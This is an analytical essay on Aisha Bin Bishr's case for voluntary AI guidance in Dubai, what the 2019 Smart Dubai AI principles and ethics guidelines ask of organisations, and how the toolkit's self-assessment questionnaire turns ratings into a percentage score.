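# Aisha Bin Bishr and Dubai's 2019 AI Principles and Ethics Guidelines

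## Aisha Bin Bishr, Smart Dubai and the case for guidance before law

Aisha Butti Bin Bishr is an Emirati specialist in digital government. From 2015 to 2020 she was Director General of Smart Dubai (now called Digital Dubai), the government office that ran the digital transformation of Dubai, the largest city in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In January 2019 the office published its Ethical AI Toolkit, a package of voluntary advice for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI). The toolkit has three parts: a short set of principles, a longer set of guidelines, and an online questionnaire that organisations use to score their own systems. Over the following year, Bin Bishr publicly defended the decision to make the toolkit voluntary. She argued that AI would need regulation, but that it was too early to write fixed rules and organisations needed guidance in the meantime.

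### From e-government to Smart Dubai

Bin Bishr came to AI from public administration. She earned a first degree in business information technology at the UAE's Higher Colleges of Technology, then an MPhil and a doctorate at Manchester Business School, according to *Dr. Aisha Bint Butti Bin Bishr*, a biography from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. Her thesis was on e-government, the delivery of public services online, which was brand new in Dubai when she began her studies.

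Bin Bishr told the trade magazine Telecom Review that her smart-city work started with a "low-profile project called Digital City". She worked on it in 2007 and 2008 at the Executive Council, which oversees Dubai's government departments, and much of the job was finding out what other cities were doing. Nothing large came of it straight away. She went on to be assistant undersecretary for support services at the federal Ministry of Labour, according to *BIN BISHR Aisha*, a profile from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. She then became Assistant Director General of the Executive Office of Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the ruler of Dubai and prime minister of the UAE.

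The old Digital City project came back in 2013 under the more fashionable name of "smart city". Bin Bishr saw an opening for it when the ruler announced that government services would be available at all hours. By her account, he approved it on the condition that people, not information technology, drive the project, which should "promote happiness, with technology only as an enabler." She led the task force from March 2014. The ruler then created a permanent office under Law No. 29 of 2015 and appointed her to head it by Decree No. 38, both effective from 26 November, Khaleej Times reported, citing the state news agency.

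Under the 2015 law, Bin Bishr's office drew up policy and strategy for information technology across Dubai's government, and every government entity had to cooperate with it. The office could propose changes to legislation, but only the ruler could issue a law. So it could produce guidelines, but not a statute, largely on its own initiative. Bin Bishr never gave this as a reason for preferring guidelines, though it probably made the choice easier. A new law in 2020 renamed the office the Smart Dubai Department and had it submit its plans and policies to the Executive Council for approval, according to Emirates 24/7's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues Law on Smart Dubai*.

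Its official aim, unusual for a technology department, was to make Dubai the happiest city on earth. "We are a tech organisation," Bin Bishr told the magazine Accounting and Business (2019), and she described technology as an enabler of "a better, happier life" for residents and visitors. The office tried to measure happiness with its Happiness Meter, which gathered people's reactions at the points where they dealt with a service provider. Decision-makers across the city saw the results on a dashboard. In a 2018 interview, GovInsider's *How AI is powering Dubai's pursuit of happiness*, she said that people were "frustrated" at having to visit a different website for each government transaction. DubaiNow, an app the government launched in 2015, put services from many departments in one place.

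A meter of this kind records whether someone liked a transaction, which is much narrower than happiness. It is also poor at detecting the harms people worry about with AI. An applicant whom an algorithm has wrongly marked down may leave the website content, because nothing on the screen shows that others were treated differently. An office that wanted AI to serve residents well needed another way to check it.

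Bin Bishr left Smart Dubai in 2020. She has been vice chair of Emaar Development, a large property developer, since December of that year, according to O'Reilly's *Aisha Bin Bishr*, the opening of a book chapter about her. Emaar's *Board of Directors* shows that she joined the company's board in 2017, while she was running Smart Dubai. She has also chaired Shaffra, which sells virtual-world platforms to businesses, and once sat on the UAE AI Council, the federal body for AI policy, according to a Forbes Middle East biography.

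### The 2017 strategy and the AI Lab

In October 2017 the federal government announced a national AI strategy and appointed Omar Al Olama as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, the world's first AI minister. Bin Bishr described the strategy's aims in a 2019 article for The National, *As the world tiptoes towards the Fourth Industrial Revolution*. The UAE was to become a world leader in AI by 2031. Government entities would adopt AI quickly, the state would write policies and legislation for fair and ethical development, and talented people would come to experiment. She also cited two forecasts that help explain the urgency. PricewaterhouseCoopers expected AI to add up to $15.7 trillion to the global economy in 2030, and a study by the Economist Intelligence Unit and Google put the gain for the UAE at $122 billion by the same year.

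Legislation was therefore on the federal programme from the start. Fifteen months before the toolkit appeared, Younus Al Nasser, Bin Bishr's deputy at Smart Dubai, went through the strategy's five themes in an interview with Express Computer, *Dubai's unique approach to AI*. One of them included a government law on the safe use of AI. The toolkit was written under a strategy that already promised a law, so it was not a rejection of legislation.

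Dubai had started on AI before the federal announcement. Cities Today's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) dates the opening of Smart Dubai's AI Lab to March 2017, and Digital Dubai's *An update on our next steps towards safe and fair AI* names IBM as its partner. The Lab looked for places in city government where AI might be useful and developed those ideas with the department concerned. Cities Today described it as "a production line of AI use cases". The Lab also trained government employees, and by the time of the GovInsider interview more than 250 had learned AI programming languages there.

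In her 2019 article, Bin Bishr reported that the Lab held 20 workshops during 2018, which identified more than 100 possible uses of AI within the Dubai government. Smart Dubai shortlisted 43 of them and was developing these into concepts and pilots with other departments, in fields from policing and security to land development, education and the environment. The figures are evidence of interest in AI but provide little evidence of results, because a pilot may never become a service and she did not say how many of the 43 had gone into use.

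The stakes of the Lab's projects varied enormously. In a February 2020 statement, Smart Dubai (2020) named three that the Lab had developed with other agencies: a service to help parents find a school, a risk engine for customs declarations, and a system for detecting when patients in emergency rooms were getting worse. A patient can die if the emergency room system misses a deterioration, whereas a bad school suggestion wastes a parent's afternoon.

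She wrote that this work led the office to ethics, after it had searched for uses of AI and begun developing projects. The office realised that in a city whose people come from more than 200 nationalities and ethnicities, any AI application had to be ethical for all residents and visitors. She did not explain how this diversity creates a risk, but a system trained on one group's records can perform badly on another, and Dubai has an unusual number of groups.

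### The argument in her own words

Bin Bishr described technology as a means in nearly everything she said in this period. In November 2018, at a Google conference on AI in Amsterdam, she told a reporter that "we don't take technology as the end goal" (Corkery, *How Dubai is striving to ensure artificial intelligence is 'ethical'*). This is partly a platitude, but it gives the argument a standard to judge by. If the purpose of AI is a better life for residents, then a system that treats some of them unfairly has failed, however much money it saves. The same idea is also a reason to hurry. Bin Bishr called AI "a significant problem solver" in the GovInsider interview, and someone who believes that will count every delayed service as a loss to the people it would have helped.

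She also told Corkery that a team at Smart Dubai was drafting principles, and that the first draft was "much aligned" with the seven that Google had issued that year. Google had written them after employees protested against its work on drone targeting for the United States military. A city government was thus drawing on a company's attempt to regulate itself, perhaps because there was little else to borrow from in 2018.

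Bin Bishr made her full case when the toolkit launched on 8 January 2019. In the announcement by Smart Dubai (2019), she said that governments, charities and companies all understood that AI regulation was needed, but that the field was "not yet mature enough to devise fixed rules to govern it". Meanwhile, "organisations still require guidance", and regulators had to begin learning how to oversee the technology "without creating restrictions that could stifle innovation". She therefore favoured advice that could change as the field changed.

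The announcement gave further reasons for one common set of advice. It said AI was moving so fast that approaches to ethics were fragmenting, with each company "dealing with ethical issues in their own way". Uncertainty about what counted as ethical might also be holding research back, since companies did not know what the government would do later. The public might trust AI more if it could see companies following advice published online.

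Bin Bishr maintained this position as she promoted Dubai's approach. On International Women's Day in March 2019, she spoke at the World Bank about the city's digital transformation. *Smart Dubai, Building The Happiest City On Earth* (Disparte, 2019) presented that transformation as an example to other governments. In her article for The National later that year, she called the toolkit a voluntary approach to managing "the tension between innovation potential and societal values". She added that a new ethics board was considering "how we enable regulation in the future".

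By February 2020 Bin Bishr's wording had shifted slightly. She now described agreement on the need for regulation as "an unofficial consensus", but said the field was not mature enough for "fixed rules or laws". Clear guidelines, she said, would "prevent a fragmented approach to ethics". Al Nasser went further in the same statement. He wanted governments to use the guidelines as a blueprint for "pragmatic AI laws and regulations", the clearest account either of them gave of what the guidance was meant to lead to.

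### Does immaturity justify voluntary guidance?

If the technology is what is immature, the argument is good against laws that prescribe technical methods, but rather weak against laws about how organisations treat people. A statute that prescribed a particular technical test for fairness in 2019 might well have been obsolete in a few years. A statute that required organisations to tell people when a machine had helped to decide their case, and to let them appeal to a person, would have aged much better, because neither duty depends on how the machine works. Bin Bishr's phrase "fixed rules" covers both kinds of law, but only the first kind needs to wait until the technology matures.

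Her point about regulators is harder to answer. Officials who have never examined an AI system will write bad rules for it, and a period of advice gives them time to see real cases. But a voluntary scheme shows them a skewed sample. Organisations that choose to assess themselves are likely to be careful, or at least to have nothing embarrassing to find, so regulators learn least about the riskiest systems.

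Dubai's own history also suggests that novelty need not prevent legislation. The emirate introduced a Data Law in 2015 even though opening government data was, as Bin Bishr told Telecom Review, "something very new to this region". She could fairly reply that a law on data mostly settles who must share what with whom, while nobody agrees on how to measure fairness in an algorithm. That seems right, but it is a reason to postpone a law on algorithmic fairness, not every law on AI.

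Shared guidelines make fragmentation less likely, because a company with no ethics policy can adopt the city's instead of inventing one. But a company that dislikes the guidelines can still follow its own policy, so Bin Bishr's word "prevent" is too strong. Her argument works better for government departments, which had a legal duty to cooperate with Smart Dubai, than for private firms, which could ignore the guidelines. Similarly, following voluntary guidelines protects a company from later legal surprises only if the eventual law resembles them. Al Nasser's hope for a blueprint suggested that it might, but bound nobody.

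In the 2020 statement, Bin Bishr put Smart Dubai at the forefront of efforts "to both embrace and regulate the technology". The office ran the Lab that produced the pilots and also wrote the ethics guidelines that applied to them. While preparing the toolkit, it consulted IBM, its partner in the Lab, along with Google, Microsoft and several government agencies. An office with 43 projects under way has a standing reason to conclude that it is too early for binding rules, so that judgement would have been more reassuring from someone with no projects of their own. None of this shows that the advice was lenient, and people who build systems do know things that outsiders don't.

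Bin Bishr gave no test in any of these statements for when the time for law had come. This is the weakest part of her case, since "not yet" can be repeated indefinitely. Her own premises suggest some signs that it has. If regulators needed to learn, law becomes reasonable once they can examine a system and reach consistent findings about it. If the guidance had to stay flexible because the field was moving, a few revisions in a row that change very little would suggest that the core is ready to be written into law. Serious harm to people who have no means of redress would be a reason to legislate, at least on redress, even if neither of those things had happened.

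By February 2020, Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority had made the toolkit mandatory for all its AI systems, which suggests that at least one large agency thought the advice definite enough to bind its own staff. This is some evidence against the claim that the field was too immature for rules. The evidence is limited because the authority required a procedure, and an organisation can complete a self-assessment faithfully and still run an unfair system.

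### From a virtual assistant to personal agents

The AI that Bin Bishr discussed in 2018 mostly answered questions. Smart Dubai's virtual assistant, Rashid, launched in 2016 on IBM's Watson technology. Its first task was to tell entrepreneurs what they needed for a business licence, but she had larger plans for it. She said in The Buzz Business' *AI powering cities of the future* that she ultimately wanted AI to let the city "talk to its people". She also described to GovInsider a future "personal concierge" that would book flights and cabs and help parents find a good school.

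In November 2026 the UAE unveiled something close to that at the national level, an AI assistant called Mira. TradeArabia's *UAE launches AI assistant 'Mira' for government services* (2026) calls it the "UAE Government Concierge Agent". An agent here is an AI system that carries out tasks for a person as well as answering questions. Residents will be able to use Mira from March 2027, according to *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* (Saseendran, 2026). Such a system would have plenty to do, since DubaiNow alone offers more than 380 services and Abu Dhabi's equivalent, Tamm, offers more than 1,200.

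Bin Bishr responded on 30 November with a comment article in The National, *Mira is a milestone* (2026). The summary beneath its headline reads, "It's important to ensure that human beings control their AI agents". This fits with what she had been saying since 2018, that technology is an enabler and its purpose is to serve people. But here residents themselves should be in charge of AI, whereas in her earlier statements they were mainly its beneficiaries, and people in companies and government departments had to be careful on their behalf.

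Control is also harder to provide with an agent than with a chatbot. When Rashid gave a wrong answer about a licence, the entrepreneur could check it before acting. An agent that files the wrong application has already acted in its user's name, so the user needs to be able to see what it did, stop it and have the result undone. Good design can let the user see and stop what the agent does. Undoing the result depends on the government department that received the application, and a resident can insist on it only if the department has a duty to correct the mistake.

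The claim that AI is too young a field for rules has become much harder to sustain now that the federal government trusts the technology enough to audit taxes with it. At a national retreat in May 2026, the government introduced its first four AI agents, including one for tax auditing and one for procurement. It plans to move half of government operations and services to AI within two years, according to the Government of Dubai Media Office.

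## What the Dubai principles and guidelines ask for

Bin Bishr preferred advice to a law, and that advice has two parts. The Dubai AI Principles are twelve short commitments under four headings: Ethics, Security, Humanity and Inclusiveness. The AI Ethics Guidelines are longer and more practical, but they cover only Ethics.

### How Smart Dubai wrote the text

The work started with benchmarking, which in policy usually means comparing what others have published. When Smart Dubai launched the toolkit, it did not list the texts it had compared. Google's was very probably among them, since Bin Bishr said the first draft was "much aligned" with it.

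The office also consulted seven government bodies: the Telecommunications Regulatory Authority, the Dubai Electronic Security Centre, the Dubai Health Authority, the Roads and Transport Authority, Dubai Municipality, the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority and the Dubai Land Department. It named Microsoft, IBM, Google, the telecoms company Etisalat and the consulting firm PwC as the private-sector organisations it consulted.

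Nearly everyone on that list builds AI, buys it or regulates it. The announcement gave the names as examples, so there may have been others, but none of the groups it named represents residents as patients, customers or job applicants. Although the health authority cares about its patients, it is also the organisation they would complain to if one of its systems got something wrong.

In *Dubai, United Arab Emirates*, a case study for a United Nations programme on smart cities, Song credits the AI Lab with creating the toolkit. Song works for Digital Dubai and is well placed to know. If that is right, the pilots and the ethics advice came from the same unit within the office.

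After the launch, Smart Dubai invited criticism from the whole AI community and began setting up an advisory board of outside and government experts to review the guidelines. It hoped the toolkit would grow into a "universal, practical and applicable framework". The UAE Government's general guide to AI praises the toolkit, but states in the same passage that "there is not one universal code of ethics". The two views are compatible if countries can share procedures without sharing a code of ethics. People in two countries may disagree about whether a decision was fair and still agree that someone should be able to appeal against it, and much of the Dubai advice is about such procedures.

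### The four principles

Song sets out the commitments under each heading, in slightly longer wording than this:

| Principle | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Ethics | Make AI systems fair; make them accountable; make them transparent; make them as explainable as technically possible |
| Security | Keep AI systems safe, secure and under human control; AI systems should not be able to hurt, destroy or deceive humans autonomously |
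| Humanity | Give AI systems human values and make them beneficial to society; have a plan for a future of increasingly intelligent AI |
| Inclusiveness | Make the governance of AI a global effort; share the benefits throughout society; promote human values, freedom and dignity; respect people's privacy |

These commitments differ greatly in scale. A company can make its own software fairer but cannot make the governance of AI a global effort. The plan for increasingly intelligent AI has no named author or deadline, so it is hard to see who would be at fault if nobody wrote one. The organisations Smart Dubai was advising mostly wanted to know whether they could launch a chatbot, but the UAE Government's guide explains the Humanity principle as keeping AI in line with human values "in both the long and short term", which is a large research problem.

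Even the values under the Ethics heading varied a little. In an article for Apolitical, a website for public servants, Smart Dubai gave its core values as "fairness, accountability, trust and explainability", with trust where the principles have transparency. An organisation can choose to be transparent, but it can't choose to be trusted, because people may distrust even a perfectly transparent system that they dislike.

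Dubai's text resembles Google's seven principles, which were that AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards and be available for uses that fit the other principles. Dubai's commitments cover most of these but omit the scientific standards and add global governance and the plan for more intelligent systems.

The two texts differ on harm. Google promised not to pursue work "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as Corkery reported. That test depends on what the technology is for, while Dubai's depends on whether the system acts autonomously. A weapon that fires only when an officer presses a button would therefore break Google's pledge but satisfy Dubai's commitment. Dubai's commitment is broader in one respect, because it also covers deception. It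 is about AI systems in general, whereas Google made a promise about its own contracts, which outsiders could check against what the company later signed.

### Who the guidelines cover, and which decisions

Smart Dubai's *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Ethics*, the toolkit's official page, describes three kinds of user: government entities that buy or build AI, companies that supply it to government or to their own customers, and interested individuals. The guidelines instead group people by what they do with a particular system.

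Much of the detail is easiest to see in a later federal text, the UAE Government's *AI Ethics* (2022), national guidelines that the UAE's AI Office issued in December 2022. By Song's account, the office produced them in collaboration with the Dubai AI Lab and with reference to Dubai's own guidelines. The first four principles are Dubai's four Ethics commitments in the same order. The definition of bias cites a dictionary entry that the drafters looked up on 4 October 2018, three months before the Dubai launch, so some of the definitions probably go back to Smart Dubai's drafting. Other passages may be newer, so a sentence in the federal text does not prove that the 2019 guidelines contained it.

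In the federal definitions, an AI developer organisation determines an AI system's purpose, designs or builds the system, or maintains and tunes it. An AI operator organisation uses the system in its work, decisions or services. It may also be the organisation that prepares the data or decides whether the project should go ahead. An AI subject is a person who uses the system, receives a service or recommendation from it, or is directly affected by its results.

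If a software company sells a program for screening job applications to an employer in Dubai, the company is the developer and the employer is the operator. The applicants are AI subjects, even if they never learn that the program exists. One organisation can hold both roles, so the employer also becomes a developer if its engineers start tuning the program.

The guidelines apply only if the filter also counts as AI. Under the federal definition, a chatbot that follows pre-written rules is not AI, but one that adjusts its behaviour after seeing past cases is. The guidelines would therefore cover a program that had learned from the employer's previous hires, but not one that rejects everyone without a driving licence. This distinction is strange from an applicant's point of view, since a badly chosen fixed rule can shut out just as many people.

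An organisation should take more care with significant decisions, which are those that could substantially affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, or that have legal or similar effects. The federal example is making an employee redundant, and refusing someone a job seems similar enough to count. A decision can also be significant because of its scale. Which article a website shows one reader matters little, but a popular site makes that choice so often that a bias in it affects many people.

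A critical decision is a significant decision about an individual with especially high stakes or a very large effect, such as a verdict that carries a life sentence. The definition covers only decisions about individuals, so the website's choices can never be critical, however much they influence an election. The government reserves its strongest safeguards for critical decisions.

Smart Dubai's *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool*, the introduction to the online questionnaire, confirms that Dubai used the same roles and divided decisions into non-significant, significant and critical. The organisation decides which category each of its decisions belongs in. The introduction also explains that "should" marks a high recommendation level and "should consider" a moderate one. None of the advice is compulsory, but the difference between the two phrases matters a good deal to someone the filter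 has rejected.

### Fairness

In GCC LexAI's *Smart Dubai AI Ethics Principles and Guidelines*, an AI-generated summary of the Dubai document, fairness covers whether the data represents the people concerned and whether the decision-making process introduces bias. Under the federal version, developers and operators should test for prejudice caused by faulty data and avoid training a system on data that is unlikely to represent the people it will be used to judge.

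The UAE Government illustrates this with its own example of a hiring filter. A company trains the filter on records of its existing employees, most of whom share an ethnic background, and the filter learns to sort applicants by name and nationality. Testing could have exposed the problem, and the company could then have balanced the training data or limited it to relevant fields.

Both remedies help, but neither is sure to work. An applicant's university and past employers are relevant to a job, but they often reveal nationality too. Balancing is difficult when the company has records of only a few hires from some group. Testing seems the best of the suggestions. The employer could submit pairs of applications that are identical except for name and nationality and see whether the scores change, though this would miss a filter that had learned to lower the scores of applicants from certain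 foreign universities.

The federal text also sets a much more demanding standard, that significant decisions should be "provably fair". Proving that a decision is fair requires a definition of fairness, and the definitions conflict. Say 100 people from each of two national groups apply for a job that requires a professional licence, and 50 in the first group hold one but only 20 in the second. A filter that passes every licence holder and nobody else treats like cases alike, but it passes 50% of one group and 20% of the other. To pass both groups at the same rate, it would have to reject some people who have the licence or accept some who don't.

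The government leans towards the first idea, advising organisations to consider whether people in the same circumstances receive equal treatment. It also asks each organisation to write down how it defines fairness and why it chose that definition. An employer could pick a definition that its filter already meets, but critics would at least have a written definition to challenge.

### Accountability

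According to GCC LexAI's summary of the Dubai document, accountability for what an AI system does should not lie with the system, and organisations should reduce the risks. So the employer cannot answer a rejected applicant by blaming the software. The federal version divides responsibility among those who design, develop and deploy a system but has no rule for how to divide it, so the software company and the employer could easily spend months blaming each other. Naming a person to investigate mistakes would help, but this is only something they "should consider".

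The most concrete requirement is a way to challenge decisions. According to GCC LexAI, the Dubai guidelines call for people to be able to contest significant automated decisions about them and, where appropriate, opt out of them. Under the federal version, the operator should provide a convenient procedure, tell people it exists, and consider having human reviewers who can overturn the result. Opting out is less useful to a job applicant than it sounds, because an employer may well start with the applications that passed the automated filter.

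One of the federal examples shows what happens without a good procedure. A foreign government's program for tracing parents who owed child maintenance often matched the wrong people, because of misspelled names or missing data. They received large bills and poor credit ratings, some had their wages frozen, and putting it right took a long time. An easy review procedure would have spared them much of that. (A simple matching program of this kind might not even count as AI under the government's own definition.)

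Operators should also check the quality of an AI system's significant decisions at least as strictly as they would check a person's. For example, if a manager would review a sample of a new recruiter's rejections, someone should review a sample of an AI hiring filter's rejections.

Under the federal guidelines, an outside auditor should examine any system that makes critical decisions, and the operator should consider publishing the audit results where the public has an interest. For life-and-death decisions, a human operator should also verify the result. The system that the Lab helped to develop for spotting deteriorating emergency patients would surely count as critical. The hiring filter probably would not, since losing one job opportunity is far less serious than a life sentence, and the employer decides how to classify it.

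The federal text is inconsistent. Its general statement on accountability provides for external audits of AI systems without restriction, but the detailed guidelines limit them to critical decisions. Someone who read only the general statement would expect an external audit of the hiring filter too.

### Transparency

Transparency in the guidelines covers both the records an organisation keeps and what it tells people. In GCC LexAI's summary of the Dubai text, traceability is something to consider for significant decisions, especially those that could cause loss or harm. Traceability means being able to find out afterwards which factors led to a result. The federal version lists what developers and operators should consider documenting: where the training data came from and how they treated it, the model's design, and every code change and who made it. Where the model allows it, developers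 should also consider logging the steps that lead to each result.

If an applicant claims that the filter marked her down for her nationality, a reviewer could use these records to check what the filter relied on in her case. If nobody kept a record, the reviewer can still reread her application and form a new opinion. That may well get her an interview, but it won't show whether other applicants have the same problem.

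The federal advice on disclosure is firmer. An operator should inform people when an AI system has made a significant decision about them, and a system that can pass for human should do so only after giving notice that it is AI. The example given is a program that phones people on behalf of its users and identifies itself at the start of every call. The employer could do the equivalent by adding a sentence to the rejection email, which would take almost no effort.

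### Explainability

Dubai committed to making AI "as explainable as technically possible". The federal guidelines deal separately with how a system works in general and why it reached a particular decision, such as turning down an applicant.

The guidelines say operators "could consider" describing in plain language what data the system takes in, what kind of algorithm it uses and which features matter most. This may explain little. In the federal text's example, a person refused a credit card might learn that the algorithm looked at credit history, age and postcode, and still not know why they were refused.

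Under the guidelines, operators should consider giving people access to the reasoning behind significant decisions about them. Where the technology does not allow this, operators can list the factors that weighed most or offer a counterfactual, which states what would have changed the result. For example, an applicant might be told, "You would have passed with two more years of experience." Most applicants would find this more useful than a description of the algorithm.

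Under the federal wording, the employer "should" tell the applicant that an AI system made the decision and give her a way to contest it, but only "should consider" telling her the reason. The government's example of a good appeals procedure is a bank that requires customers to justify their challenge on a form, partly to discourage frivolous challenges. An applicant who didn't know why the filter rejected her would have almost nothing to write on such a form.

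The phrase "technically possible" also creates a loophole, because the federal guideline limits explanations to what current research and "the choice of model" allow, and the organisation chooses the model. An employer can therefore reduce its own duty to explain by buying an opaque hiring filter when a simpler one would have worked. The government closes most of this loophole for critical decisions by saying that operators should avoid systems that cannot meet meaningful standards of accountability and transparency, but it leaves the loophole open for decisions that are significant but not critical, like most hiring.

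Lawmakers elsewhere have been stricter. The same federal text cites an American rule that lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons, and may not just say that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The rule applies whatever method the lender uses.

### The principles without guidelines

Smart Dubai's toolkit page presents the guidelines as an expansion of the Ethics principle, and Song describes them the same way. The other eight commitments, on security, humanity and inclusiveness, had no detailed guidance in 2019.

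Part of the reason may be that they seemed remote. A March 2019 article in Cities Today on Smart Dubai's approach described AI that surpasses the human brain as still too far off, with discussion centred on "ethics, morality, and limitations". An office with dozens of pilots to supervise could reasonably start with bias and appeals. But remoteness explains only the missing advice on increasingly intelligent AI. Safety and human control were already practical questions in 2019 for anyone putting software into an emergency room, where staff need to know what to do when it fails. Privacy was also a practical question, since the employer's filter holds thousands of people's work histories, but the guidelines did not expand on the commitment to respect people's privacy.

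A guideline could have clarified the ban on autonomous harm. Read literally, the ban rules out any AI system that is *able* to hurt someone autonomously. That includes driverless cars, yet Corkery reported that Dubai's ruler wanted 25% of journeys in the emirate to be in automated transport by 2030. Presumably the ban was aimed either at systems designed to harm people or at systems whose makers took too little care. An engineer working on a driverless taxi would need to know which standard applied.

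Some of the Ethics guidance overlaps with the missing parts. A person who can overturn the filter's decision has some control over it, though only after the decision is made. The federal version requires a system that convincingly imitates a human to identify itself as a machine. This prevents one kind of deception, but it doesn't stop the system from giving false information after identifying itself.

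The 2022 federal text has entries on control and deception. Designated people should be able to override a system that significantly affects lives, or reverse its decisions, and operators should test a fallback plan. The entry on deception is less detailed. Developers should build AI "to serve and inform", and the points beside it are about impartiality, safety standards and an arms race in autonomous weapons. None of the eight federal principles is about planning for increasingly intelligent AI.

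Dubai's self-assessment tool has the same four parts as the guidelines, so in 2019 it had no section on safety, human control or privacy.

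## How the self-assessment tool scores an AI system

The self-assessment tool gives a single AI system a percentage score against the AI Ethics Guidelines. The system's developer or operator can complete the assessment. Smart Dubai intended teams to use the tool from the first idea to maintenance of the finished product, so that they would think about ethical problems throughout.

### Filling in the questionnaire

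An employer assessing its hiring filter would start with a tab for general information and classification, where it would describe the filter's purpose and use a table to classify the filter's decisions. This classification determines which guidelines apply.

The employer then works through the questionnaire's four parts. It rates its own performance on each applicable guideline as "Full", "Partial", "None" or "Not applicable", and it should explain any "Not applicable" in the answer column. The questionnaire lists suggested mitigations under the guidelines, which are practical steps towards meeting them, and the employer marks the ones it has taken. Some mitigations come with further questions. The suggestions are only examples, and the employer can write in its own measures if none of them fits.

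The mitigations don't seem to affect the score. The scoring formula uses only the ratings, and Smart Dubai notes that the ratings, mitigations and answers are "not necessarily directly relevant", presumably to one another. An employer could therefore mark no mitigations under a guideline, rate itself "Full" and get full marks. The suggested mitigations are still useful to a team that doesn't know where to begin, and marking them leaves a record that a sceptical colleague could compare with the rating.

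The results page then shows the percentage and any important gaps. When Smart Dubai wrote the page's explanation, it was still working on an automatic download of the full results, so organisations that needed the details immediately had to contact the office.

### From ratings to a percentage

A "Full" rating earns 1 point, "Partial" earns 0.7, and "None" and "Not applicable" both earn 0. The tool multiplies each guideline's points by a weight, which is higher for a guideline that says "should" than for one that says "should consider". It adds up the results and divides them by the total the system would have earned with "Full" on everything:

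Score = (sum of weight × points) ÷ (sum of weights) × 100%

Smart Dubai's explanation does not give the weights as numbers. Suppose they are 2 for "should" and 1 for "should consider", and that the employer has only five guidelines to answer, fewer than in a real assessment. The employer tells every applicant that an AI system was involved, and it keeps good records of its training data. It has an appeals procedure that few applicants can find, and it gives reasons to some applicants. It has never tested the filter for bias.

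| Guideline | Assumed weight | Rating | Weight × points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell applicants that AI made the decision | 2 | Full | 2.0 |
| Give applicants a way to challenge it | 2 | Partial | 1.4 |
| Test the filter for bias | 2 | None | 0.0 |
| Document the training data | 1 | Full | 1.0 |
| Give applicants the reasons | 1 | Partial | 0.7 |
| Total | 8 | | 5.1 |

The hiring filter scores 5.1 out of a possible 8, or 63.75%. This puts it in Smart Dubai's moderate band, from 50% to 70%, where improvements are encouraged. A score above 70% is "decent". If the score is below 50%, the organisation should put more mitigations in place before the project goes ahead.

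The assumed weights matter little here, because the filter would be rated moderate whether both kinds of guideline counted equally or a "should" counted for more than a "should consider". With equal weights, it would score 68%. If a "should" counted three times as much, it would score about 62%, and no heavier weight on the "should" guidelines would bring it below 56%.

### Performance alerts

The employer would also see one performance alert, for bias testing. The tool raises an alert when a guideline that uses the word "should" applies to the type of decision and the employer has taken no measures towards it. The guideline's number appears in a red box, so the employer can look it up in the full guidelines.

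An alert carries stronger advice than the moderate band. Smart Dubai encourages organisations to improve a system that scores 63.75%, but says they should deal with the guidelines in the red boxes before bringing the project forward. An organisation that followed only the band might launch the filter before testing it. Following the alert would mean testing first, which is better when the filter may be rejecting people for their nationality.

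An employer may know what is missing without knowing how to supply it, and a small company may have no one who can test software for bias. Smart Dubai's *Ethical AI Toolkit request for information* (2020) invited companies, universities and other public bodies to propose tools that would "lower the 'red flags'" raised by the questionnaire. If the office told developers to explain their systems better, it wanted to provide tools for doing so or direct developers to them. It preferred tools that organisations could use without help, and it thought the market was already producing some for finding bias, explaining systems and protecting privacy.

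### What a good average can hide

In a weighted average, good work on one guideline makes up for neglect of another. With the same assumed weights, an employer that has ten "should" guidelines and ten "should consider" guidelines to answer can score at most 30. If it meets every guideline except the one on bias testing, it scores 28 out of 30, or 93%. If it ignores four of the ten "should" guidelines and meets all the others, it still scores 73%, which counts as decent.

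This kind of compensation makes little ethical sense, because careful records do nothing for an applicant whom the filter has rejected for her name. The alerts are a good remedy if people look at them. The employer with 73% would see four red boxes on its results page, but it could easily present the percentage to senior managers and leave out the list of guideline numbers. Smart Dubai could have prevented this by refusing to call any system decent while it had an open alert.

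Neglecting a "should consider" guideline never triggers an alert, so the alerts also miss a large part of the guidelines. If the Dubai questionnaire grades giving reasons as the federal text does, an employer that never tells anyone why the filter rejected them will see no alert about it. In the example with twenty guidelines, an employer that met every "should" and ignored every "should consider" would score 67% with no red boxes.

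An organisation that rates itself "Partial" on every guideline scores 70%, whatever the weights are, because each "Partial" earns seven tenths of the available points. It gets no alerts, since it has taken some measures on every guideline. A score of 70% is still moderate, because a decent score must be higher, but a single "Full" on even a minor guideline would move the system into the top band. An employer could reach that band with a half-finished bias test, a half-working appeals procedure and one well-kept set of records.

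Because "Partial" earns 0.7 points, starting on a guideline earns more than twice as much as finishing it. This can be defended, since Smart Dubai wanted people to use the tool from the earliest stage of a project. The first bias test an employer runs will probably find the worst problems, so it may well deserve most of the credit. The scoring is harder to defend for appeals. A procedure that lets applicants complain but gives nobody the power to overturn the filter's decision arguably counts as partial, yet it is worth almost nothing to the applicant. If "Partial" earned half a point, partial compliance with every guideline would score 50%, at the bottom of the moderate band, which seems fairer.

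The bands are also the same whatever the stakes. A score of 71% rates as decent for both an emergency-room system and a school finder. The emergency-room system should have more guidelines to answer because its decisions are critical, but it can fall short of them by the same percentage. Most hospitals would want a higher pass mark for software that monitors patients.

### Guidelines that do not apply

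Some guidelines do not apply to every system. For example, the owner of a hiring filter that never talks to anyone could honestly answer "Not applicable" to a guideline about telling people they are talking to a machine. It is unclear how that answer affects the score.

Smart Dubai gives "Not applicable" zero points, the same as "None", and calculates the percentage over "all applicable guidelines". It defines applicability by the type of decision. Read literally, this means a guideline that applies to significant decisions counts towards the maximum even when the organisation has marked it "Not applicable", so the organisation loses marks for an honest answer. The zero-point value supports this reading, since a guideline left out of the calculation would not need a value. But a system with one irrelevant guideline could then never reach 100%, which Smart Dubai may not have intended.

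Suppose the employer in the first example had marked bias testing as "Not applicable" instead of "None". If the guideline still counts toward the maximum score, the result is still 63.75%. If it doesn't, the filter scores 5.1 out of 6, or 85%, and moves from moderate to well inside the decent band without any change to the software.

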